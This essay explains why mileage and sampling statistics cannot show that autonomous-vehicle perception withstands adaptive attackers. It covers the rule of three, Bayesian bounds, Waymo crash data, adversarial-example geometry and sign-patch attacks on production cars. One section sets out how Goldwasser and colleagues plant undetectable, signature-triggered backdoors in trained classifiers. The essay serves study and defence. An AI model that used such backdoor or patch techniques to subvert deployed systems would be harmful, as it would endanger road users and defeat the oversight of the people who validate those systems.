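# Why statistical validation of vehicle perception cannot demonstrate robustness against adaptive attackers

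## What does validation by mileage and sampling measure?

An automated vehicle's perception system is the sensors and software it uses to detect and classify what is around it. The sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combines their signals into one picture of the scene and identifies other road users, lanes, drivable space and traffic lights. Further software predicts how the road users will move, plans a path, and steers and brakes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this as a loop that repeats throughout a journey, with a second channel that checks each planned manoeuvre and can switch the vehicle to a fallback.

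Much vehicle perception software is built with machine learning. Engineers train a neural network on labelled examples instead of specifying what a pedestrian looks like, so the usual ways of showing that a design is correct do not apply. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, conclude that developers will inevitably rely more on testing the software on roads and in simulation and counting its failures.

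Mileage and sampling results depend on where and when the vehicle drives. The *operational distribution* is the set of probabilities of a vehicle meeting different scenes in ordinary use, without an attacker. For example, following a delivery van on a dry afternoon is common, while meeting an unlit cyclist in heavy rain is rare. The operational design domain bounds this distribution. It consists of the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as certain streets, hours or kinds of weather. Two fleets with the same domain can have different distributions if one mostly does airport runs and the other mostly drives in a bar district at night.

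The *natural failure rate* is the average number of failures per mile, hour or scene when the scenes come from the operational distribution. A scene that always causes a failure adds to the rate only in proportion to how often it occurs. If it occurs once in a billion miles, it adds one failure per billion miles.

It is hard to decide what counts as a perception failure. A system can miss a pedestrian who is there (a false negative) or brake for one who isn't (a false positive). Salako and Muhammad show that records which combine the two can lead an assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The assessor also has to establish what the right answer was. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Mileage testing mostly avoids these problems by counting crashes, injuries or deaths,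 which are hard to miss. But these counts measure the performance of the whole vehicle, so they omit perception errors that happened on an empty road or that the checking channel caught.

An *acceptance criterion* is the limit that the evidence must meet for approval. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers define their own criteria under it and must show that the vehicle poses no more risk than a manually driven one in comparable service. A footnote gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. These details come from the 2022 text, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) later amended. The figure concerns accidents, and the regulation refers to a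 separate UN rule for protection against unauthorised access.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a vehicle drives $n$ miles and nothing goes wrong. How high could its failure rate still be?

The standard answer treats the miles as *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) trials. "Identically distributed" means that every mile has the same probability of failure, $p$, because the vehicle stays the same and the scenes keep coming from the same operational distribution. "Independent" means that, for a given $p$, the outcome of one mile does not change the probability of failure on the next. The miles are like tosses of a heavily biased coin whose exact bias is unknown.

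The chance of one clean mile is $1-p$, so the chance of $n$ clean miles in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For a large $p$ that is a tiny number, which is why a long clean run counts against large values of $p$. Now find the value of $p$ at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the approximation, 3 divided by the number of trials, the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure give an upper limit of 2.95%, and a thousand give about 0.3%. To halve the limit, a tester has to double the driving. If there is one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

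The "95% confidence" attached to this limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, the test would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability would require assumptions about how plausible the various rates were before the test.

The method's great attraction is that the derivation doesn't depend on knowing how the system works, how many kinds of scene exist or which of them are dangerous. Given enough miles, a tester who has never thought of horses will still sample them at the rate they occur.

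It is also expensive. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, put the American human record into this formula. In 2013 there were 32,719 deaths on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Setting $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. For commoner events the sum is much kinder. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the same formula asks for roughly 3.9 million and 1.6 million clean miles.

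The figure of 275 million miles assumes that no deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The safer the vehicle, the longer it takes to observe 96 deaths, and the harder its fatality rate is to measure.

The same calculation applies to the EU's indicative figure, with hours in place of miles. Three divided by $10^{-7}$ is 30 million fatality-free hours, which a thousand vehicles running around the clock would take almost three and a half years to accumulate. At a city speed of 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles. The criterion is then equivalent to 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American average for human drivers.

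The formula also covers samples of scenes or images, where $n$ is the number of scenes that the system handled without error. Here independence needs more care. A camera takes many pictures of one junction in a few seconds, and if the system misreads the first it will probably misread the rest; a thousand such frames are nowhere near a thousand trials. Salako and Muhammad, who count each decision of a safety monitor as one trial, concede that for successive decisions the i.i.d. assumption is "only approximate, at best". (Testers can also draw the dangerous scenes more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards, which cuts the number of trials.)

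### What evidence from before the road test changes

The figure of 275 million miles does not account for what a developer already knows before putting a car on the road. By then the developer has run simulations, may have verified a simple emergency-stop subsystem by conventional means, and has some history from similar systems.

Assessors usually use Bayesian inference to include prior knowledge. They start with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior, and update it as the vehicle accumulates miles. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify an entire distribution. An assessor who picks a mathematically convenient one introduces assumptions that no evidence supports.

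*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the engineers met their target", and then calculates with the most pessimistic prior that fits the statement. Researchers including Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, where any failure is serious. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues extended it to cars, where crashes sometimes occur.

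In their worked case the engineering target is $\varepsilon = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ deaths per mile, a hundred times better than human drivers. The assessor's prior confidence that the car meets it is $\theta$. The claim to establish is much more modest, that the car is at least as safe as a human, so $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. With no deaths in the data, the worst prior puts the whole of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, where the car is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ clean miles the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

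$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for the distance gives, very nearly,

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\big(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\theta = 0.9$, the required mileage is 69 million, a quarter of the RAND figure. With $\theta = 0.1$, it rises to 476 million. At $\theta = 0.5$ it is 273 million, almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock found without a prior. At $\theta = 0.95$ it is zero, because the assessor already had the required confidence before any test driving.

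In that last case, the miles only add to a belief that had to come from somewhere else, and if the belief was unfounded, 69 million miles is too few. The method gives some protection against wishful thinking, because with this prior no distance will support a claim better than $\varepsilon$. It also requires many more miles once deaths have occurred. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 43 deaths on record, it would take 79 billion miles to support a claim that the vehicles are 20% better than human drivers, against about 5 billion by RAND's classical test.

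### What has to stay the same

All of these calculations, classical and Bayesian, extrapolate from past driving to future driving. They hold if the vehicle, its surroundings and the way people use it stay similar.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more test miles a company needs when future driving may not resemble past driving. In their example, a company has driven 69 million clean miles in City A and wants to open in City B. If it is certain that the car will be no less safe there, it needs no new miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more. At 80%, it needs around 170 million, well over twice the City A total. City B can require more miles than City A, even though the company starts with some evidence about it, because the strong prior belief that the engineers met their target applied to City A. For City B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car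 is probably no less safe. The same numbers apply to a new version of the software in City A, and automated vehicles get new software often.

The assumption of sameness is never quite true. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, grants that it is normally wrong but defends the calculation, because a claim that would fail even if every past mile were fully relevant certainly fails in the real world. Littlewood and Strigini made the same argument about airliners in 1993. The target was a probability of $10^{-9}$ of an accident per hour, for which the rule of three requires three billion accident-free hours, and the flying that manufacturers did before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence they already had.

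This is a good defence of using the method to refute exaggerated claims. To use it to support a claim, the assessor also has to argue that the changes are small or that they don't make things worse. For ordinary traffic, that argument is often reasonable. Weather and road layouts vary within fairly well-known limits, a move to a new city is foreseeable, and other drivers don't base their behaviour on the perception system's errors.

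### What the fleets show by now

Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure assumes a fleet of 100 cars. When they wrote, Google's whole test fleet had 55, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. In the exchange that Strigini was answering, the software engineering researcher Derek Jones called the figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that these are different questions. Kalra and Paddock asked how to show that a vehicle is safe enough *before* it is allowed onto the roads in large numbers. A large fleet's record will show whether the vehicle was safe enough, but only after people on the road have been exposed to the risk.

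Google's project became the robotaxi operator Waymo, which now has that record. Waymo reports on its public safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. That is about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but even its 95% upper limit, just under eight, gives a rate of about 0.03 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers.

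Comparisons like this can mislead, partly because people don't report all their crashes, while the operator has to report even minor ones, and partly because some streets are much more dangerous than others. Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive and corrects the count of human injury crashes for underreporting. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applies this method to the first 56.7 million miles.

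The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has also checked Waymo's crash record. It took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, and kept the police-reportable crashes, meaning those a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could do this analysis only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

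The evidence on deaths is still limited. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, 271.3 million miles would include about three deaths, which makes the distance only just long enough for a record with no deaths to be informative. But the RAND calculation assumes such a record, and these miles were not free of deaths. Waymo does not count fatal crashes separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result, and instead includes them with serious injuries. The total also combines many software versions, and the comparison excludes freeways and includes no appreciable driving in snow.

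Even so, the fleet has driven far enough to show that its natural failure rate for injuries is low. In ordinary traffic on the surface streets of a few warm American cities, these vehicles injure people far less often than human drivers do. Nobody had this kind of knowledge in 2016.

No one drove those miles to search for the scene that the cars handle worst. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately made or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would typically still read it correctly. On the road it could be a printed patch on a stop sign, or a shape projected onto the tarmac. The simplest attacker puts up one such patch and leaves it there, whatever the manufacturer does next. An *adaptive* attacker studies the system and its defences, and chooses inputs, places and times to make it fail. If the manufacturer adds a filter that recognises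 printed patches, the adaptive attacker gets a car with the filter and keeps changing the patch until the filter misses it, or switches to the projector.

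## Why does a low failure rate not bound the worst case?

A test fleet measures how often errors occur in ordinary traffic. An attacker at a junction needs only one change to that scene, within the attacker's means, that causes an error. The fleet's error rate can be almost zero even if such a change exists in every scene the fleet encounters.

The *error set*, $E$, consists of all the inputs on which the perception system gives a wrong output. If $D$ is the operational distribution, the natural failure rate per scene is the probability that $D$ gives to this set:

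$$\mu(E) = \Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,x \in E\,].$$

To describe the attacker, the assessor has to fix a *threat set*, $T(x)$: the versions of a scene $x$ that the attacker could produce. It might contain every version in which the stop sign carries one sticker no bigger than a hand. The *attacked risk* is the probability that at least one of those versions is an error:

$$R_T = \Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,\text{some } x' \in T(x) \text{ lies in } E\,].$$

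The scene is still random here, but the attacker picks the change, so a scene counts as a failure if even one permitted sticker works, however many others are harmless. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) defines risk this way for changes up to a distance $r$ from the original. At $r=0$ the attacker can change nothing, so this risk equals the natural failure rate. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) allows any set of permitted changes, including ones that no distance describes, such as erasing pixels. Modeling stickers and projected light also requires this more general definition.

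A *worst-case claim* covers every input in a threat set, for instance that no sticker of a certain size makes the car miss the sign. An attacker can always leave the scene alone, so the attacked risk $R_T$ is never lower than the natural failure rate. A low natural failure rate is therefore necessary for robustness, but the definitions do not make it sufficient, because they put no upper limit on $R_T$ except 1.

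Definitions differ on what counts as an error after a scene is changed. If someone repaints a 30 sign as a flawless 80 and the car reads 80, Diochnos and colleagues would count no error, because they compare the output with what the changed scene really shows. Dohmatob compares it with the right answer for the original scene and would count an error. On Dohmatob's definition, some attacked risk can remain even for a classifier that never errs in ordinary use, because if the permitted changes can turn one kind of sign into another, no classifier can be right about both. The two definitions agree when the changes are small enough to preserve the sign's true meaning, which is the case considered below.

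For ordinary driving, the average failure rate is often the right thing to measure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), by Xingyu Zhao, who led the work on Bayesian mileage calculations for cars, links the share of random changes that cause an error to safety and reliability, and worst-case robustness to security. In a benign environment, it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold, and zero errors are usually unnecessary. Conditions such as rain are not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, but an attacker's inputs can be, so the average is poor evidence of robustness against an attacker.

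### A secret pattern in 40 pixels

Each pixel in a camera image can have a brightness from 0 to 255, and the lowest bit of that number determines whether it is odd or even. A classifier could be right about every image except those in which the lowest bits of 40 particular pixels form one secret pattern of odd and even values.

Sensor noise makes the lowest bits of ordinary images close to random. A random image then matches the pattern with probability $2^{-40}$, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The chance that a billion random tests all miss it is

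$$(1-2^{-40})^{10^9} \approx e^{-0.0009} \approx 99.9\%.$$

After a billion tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three failures per billion images. That limit is correct, and the true rate is more than 3,000 times lower than the limit.

An attacker who knows the pattern can reproduce it in any image by changing each mismatched pixel by one grey level. A brightness of 0 becomes 1, 255 becomes 254, and any value between them can move either way. About half of the 40 pixels will already match, so a typical image needs about 20 changes and no image needs more than 40, all too small for anyone to see. If the threat set allows a change of one grey level in up to 40 pixels, the attacker can make every image trigger the error, so the attacked risk is exactly 1.

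Stricter testing doesn't help, because each pixel added to the pattern halves the natural failure rate but requires at most one more change from the attacker. With 100 pixels, the failure rate falls below $10^{-30}$ and the attacked risk is still 1. So an assessor cannot infer a low attacked risk from any nonzero failure rate, however small, without knowing more about the error set.

The example simplifies a construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The construction divides an input's values into $n$ groups and checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. A given input passes all $n$ checks with probability $2^{-n}$, but an attacker can make it pass by changing at most one value per group. The attacker can choose which value to change in each group, so there are many ways to trigger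 the same flaw.

The toy case disproves the inference from a low failure rate to a safe worst case, but two things limit what it shows about cars. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern and can only try patterns one after another would need about 550 billion attempts on average. And nobody can set the lowest bit of a chosen pixel by putting a sticker on a road sign, because the camera's noise would scramble it. The toy case is also no evidence that real networks have flaws of this shape.

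### Errors near almost every input

For some simple input distributions, a small natural failure rate provably implies a high error rate under attack, whatever the classifier. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are strings of random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all 10,000-bit strings, an attacker who may change about 117 bits of a string can raise the error to 50%, and one who may change about 234 bits, or 2.3% of the input, can raise it to 99%. This happens because, in a space with so many dimensions, almost all points lie close to any set that contains 1% of them. Camera images are very different from random bits, and Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds don't cover them.

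Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks in the normal way on an equally artificial problem. The inputs are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to identify which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, which puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at 1.5 in ten million.

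A search algorithm then started from an ordinary point and moved in small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss, the score that training tries to reduce, while staying on the sphere. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from ordinary points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Every error was a legitimate input that random sampling could in principle have drawn, but 20 million draws had not produced any of them.

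A simpler network on the same problem shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, and it makes no errors exactly when all 500 lie in a known range. Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, again saw no errors in 20 million tests, and estimated its error rate at around $10^{-20}$. Yet 325 of the 500 numbers were outside the range. The network adds up all 500 contributions, so the mistakes cancel on a typical point, but an attacker can move the point in directions where they don't cancel.

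They also started the simpler network from a perfect solution and let training continue. The average loss, the only measure training used, kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. This outcome is not inevitable. With an unlimited supply of training points, the same design reached a perfect solution, and in experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

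### Why random noise misses the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, bring the same geometry closer to real images. They take one correctly classified image, $x_0$, and add Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong is $\mu$. (This is a failure rate around a single image, so it stands in for the natural failure rate of a whole fleet without being the same thing.)

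Suppose first that the boundary between right and wrong is flat near $x_0$, at a distance $d$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. A noisy copy is wrong when it exceeds $d$, so

$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

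Ford and colleagues work this through for 32-by-32-pixel colour images, which have 3,072 values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy is $\sigma\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$ away. The noise is 24 times as large as the smallest change that causes an error, yet it causes one only 1 time in 100. This is because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and hardly any of it goes toward the boundary, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into that one direction. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

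*Robustness to a change of a given size requires a sufficiently low failure rate.* To keep the nearest error at a distance of 0.5, the network needs an error rate of no more than three in ten million in this noise, and about ten million samples without an error would support a rate that low. For a distance of 1, the rate has to be $\Phi(-10)$, or roughly $10^{-23}$. By the rule of three, that takes about $4\times10^{23}$ samples without an error, and at a million images a second the test would last 12 billion years. Yet a distance of 1 is a small change to such an image, fewer than five grey levels per value if spread evenly.

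Real decision boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one test, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error at 0.024 that the poodle rate had not indicated, in which the network labeled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

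The flat-boundary formula is easy to confuse with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which contains the same expression but holds for an error set of any shape, and therefore for any network. If the error rate in noise, $\mu$, is below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The theorem gives no distance for the clean image from which the copies were made. It also sets only a maximum distance for the noisy copies, so the errors may be much closer.

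Both gaps matter in practice. Ford and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit network trained on attacked images. It resisted small changes to clean digits but correctly classified only 78% of digits in strong noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. Its boundary is far from flat, so the formula does not apply.

The 40-pixel classifier breaks the formula in the dangerous direction. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ scrambles the lowest bits, so the error rate stays at $2^{-40}$, and a flat boundary with that rate would lie at a distance of 0.70. The real nearest error is never further than $\sqrt{40}/255 \approx 0.025$, which is 28 times closer. The theorem still holds, since 0.025 is below the maximum. A tester who had used the formula to turn a superb noise result into a safety margin would be badly wrong. (Randomized smoothing does derive a guarantee from noisy samples, but only for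 a modified classifier that averages its answers over the noise.)

### The same calculation on traffic signs

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, run the calculation the other way. They fix the distance $\varepsilon$ to a flat boundary and ask how often a random change will cross it. For changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ in $n$ dimensions, the probability is at most

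$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Earlier work had found a similar gap: in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the robustness of linear classifiers to random noise exceeds their robustness to attack by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs, among other images. Each network had to tell two types of sign apart, and the typical network classified 98.5% of unseen images correctly. A simple gradient-based attack succeeded on 77% of the images. For each of those, they then tried 2,000 random changes, up to twice the size of the smallest attack they had found for it. The random changes caused errors on 0.36% of these images, so a tester relying on random changes of that size would have missed the vulnerability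 in nearly all of them.

Larger noise exposed more of the attackable signs, 5% at up to five times the size of the attack and 36% at up to ten times. With 2,700 values per image, a flat boundary would let at most about one image in 800 fail in 2,000 tries at ten times the size. Either the real boundaries curve toward the image, or the attack missed some nearer errors. So the flat model exaggerates how hard it is for noise to expose these weaknesses, at least in small pictures. But in large photographs with 150,528 values, an attack succeeded on 94% of images for one widely used network, and noise ten times as large exposed only 2.5% of them.

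Researchers disagree about how much training on noisy images protects networks against attack. Sutton and colleagues found that it barely reduced the networks' susceptibility and greatly reduced their accuracy. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate improvement. They recommend noise tests as a check on proposed defences, because several defences that later failed had also brought no improvement in noise. It is sensible to treat improvement in noise as a necessary condition, so that a defence that brings none deserves suspicion, but such improvement is not enough to show that a defence withstands attack.

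### The attacker breaks both halves of "i.i.d."

The mileage calculations assume that scenes are independent and identically distributed. In a lecture summary titled *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) points out that an attacker violates each assumption separately. Attackers can violate the assumption of identical distribution by presenting unusual inputs that were rare or absent in the test distribution, such as a stop sign with carefully placed stickers. Everything above concerns this assumption.

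An attacker can also break the independence assumption more crudely, by finding one input that causes a mistake and presenting it repeatedly. The input can be an unaltered scene that the system happens to misread. Suppose a system misreads one scene in a million. If a thousand cars each pass through one ordinary scene, they will produce 0.001 failures on average. An attacker who finds one of the failing scenes and rebuilds it beside a road that a thousand of these cars use each day could cause a thousand failures a day, because the cars all run the same software. The tester correctly measured the share of scenes that cause errors, but the attacker has changed how often the cars meet one of them.

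When samples are correlated because they come from filming one junction many times, the tester can space them out. But an attacker can create a correlation after testing ends, and no sampling plan can remove it.

Goodfellow also stresses who commits first. If the attacker has to commit to an attack first, the defender can train on it and usually wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished system and adapt, which Goodfellow calls the main reason the problem is unsolved. A manufacturer commits first when it freezes its software, validates it and sells it.

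### When no practical test can find the flaw

Random sampling is a weak way to look for errors, and a better test might have found the pattern in the 40 pixels. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in one situation, where the attacker trained the model, no practical test will find such a pattern.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a model that does well on the bank's test data but contains a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets the company get any application approved by changing it slightly. A carmaker that buys its perception network from a supplier is in the same position as the bank.

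Goldwasser and colleagues build the backdoor from a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can verify. The trainer adds a component to the finished classifier. This component treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier and gives the output the trainer wants. Otherwise the classifier works as before. The trainer can give any input a valid signature by changing a small number of its values, while anyone else would have to forge one.

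Like much of modern cryptography, the theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by feeding inputs to the model and observing the outputs. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the signature.

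Suppose the honest procedure would have produced a perfectly robust classifier. The backdoored version agrees with it on every input that a tester can find, but close to every input there is another on which the backdoored version fails. The attacked risk is 0 for the robust classifier and 1 for the backdoored one, yet their test records look the same. Road testing and simulation both work by presenting inputs and checking outputs, so this result applies to both, however many miles they cover.

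An engineer who opened the file might notice the extra component, but no efficient method would find an input that triggers it. For two training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot detect a backdoor. The trainer runs the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. The proofs assume that two problems are hard to solve, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and one about finding a hidden cluster in a random network. Any efficient checker that approved the honestly trained, robust models from such a method would approve the backdoored ones almost as often, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor.

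The theorem holds only if the trainer is malicious, the tester has limited computing power and the cryptographic problems it relies on are hard. A customer can sometimes rule out malicious training by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the supplier followed the procedure, although Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this is harder when the supplier also provides the expertise. The stronger result covers only networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than the networks in a car.

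The theorem also does not imply that an honestly trained network contains undetectable flaws. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish naturally occurring adversarial examples, which anyone can potentially exploit, from planted ones, which only someone with the key can exploit. Even the key may give little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice-based construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

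Bogdanov and colleagues have since proved that some deep networks can be backdoored so that they are statistically very similar to honest ones. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling the two apart. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers. The backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, which is the reverse of the usual weakness. An attacker could use this to hide something from a detector.

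Their proof also implies that honest networks of this design contain such pairs of inputs, but that no efficient algorithm can find them, so neither a tester nor an attacker could use them. Whether a weakness exists is therefore a separate question from how hard it is to find. No theorem settles either question for the perception networks that companies actually train, so the evidence has to come from attacking them.

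## How do accurate perception systems fare under attack?

Researchers usually measure an attack's effect with the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which one fixed attack causes a defined failure. The rate depends on what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which changes to an image will increase the network's error fastest. A *black-box* attacker doesn't have the weights, and often has to design the attack on a public network and hope that it also works on the target.

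White-box attacks on a single network produce some of the largest gaps between ordinary and attacked performance. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on the network that openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. The researchers altered the part of each video frame that showed this car. When the car was within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by an average of 0.30 metres, while an attack that refined its changes step by step shifted it by 34.45 metres, enough to make a car just ahead seem a comfortable distance away. Testing with noise alone would have made the network look very stable. However, the changes were made digitally to recorded video, so no vehicle reacted to the wrong estimates.

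In the same study, a version of the widely used YOLOv8 that detects stop signs found 89% of them under the step-by-step attack but only 63% in noisy images. An attacker who can make any change that the noise makes can always do at least as much damage, so either the attack was limited to smaller changes than the noise, or its search missed the most damaging ones. A measured attack success rate is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker under the same limit could achieve.

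### Four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Each car recognises stop signs, speed limits or both, and displays them to the driver. The cars recognised unaltered signs correctly in all 15 runs.

Wang and colleagues then stuck printed patches on the signs. They designed the patches using three published attacks for hiding a sign from a detector and two public networks, without access to the cars' software. They tested 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign, three times each. The car missed the sign in all three runs for two combinations and recognised it in every run for the other 28. The attacks' success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original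 papers had reported for black-box attacks, mostly on research networks.

Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of one car. One used an attack with a reported average success rate of 18.9% on research networks. That low average gives the car little protection, because an attacker who knows which patch works has no reason to use the others.

Three runs are also too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination well. Zero successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, by the formula behind the rule of three. The team drove at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park they used, and only on sunny afternoons.

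They did find a plausible reason why hiding attacks might fail. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and drove past the spot up to a minute later. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only once during its approach. If there are $m$ moments at which it could register the sign, and an attack fools the detector at each with probability $f$, then

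$$\Pr[\text{real sign stays hidden}] = f^m, \qquad \Pr[\text{false sign appears}] = 1-(1-f)^m.$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the hiding attack works 3% of the time and the false sign 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to the three published attacks, this time with white-box access to research detectors. The patches made the detectors miss the sign in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames, but the estimated chances of hiding it from a car with memory were 7%, 45% and 5%, respectively. The paper that introduced the second attack also included a false-sign attack, whose estimated chance of success was 88%.

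However, memory can't fully explain the car park results. The only car without memory resisted all six stop-sign patches, and the car that two of the patches fooled had memory. The formula also treats the moments as independent. If a patch that fools the detector at one moment tends to fool it at the next, hiding attacks will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and false signs will succeed less often.

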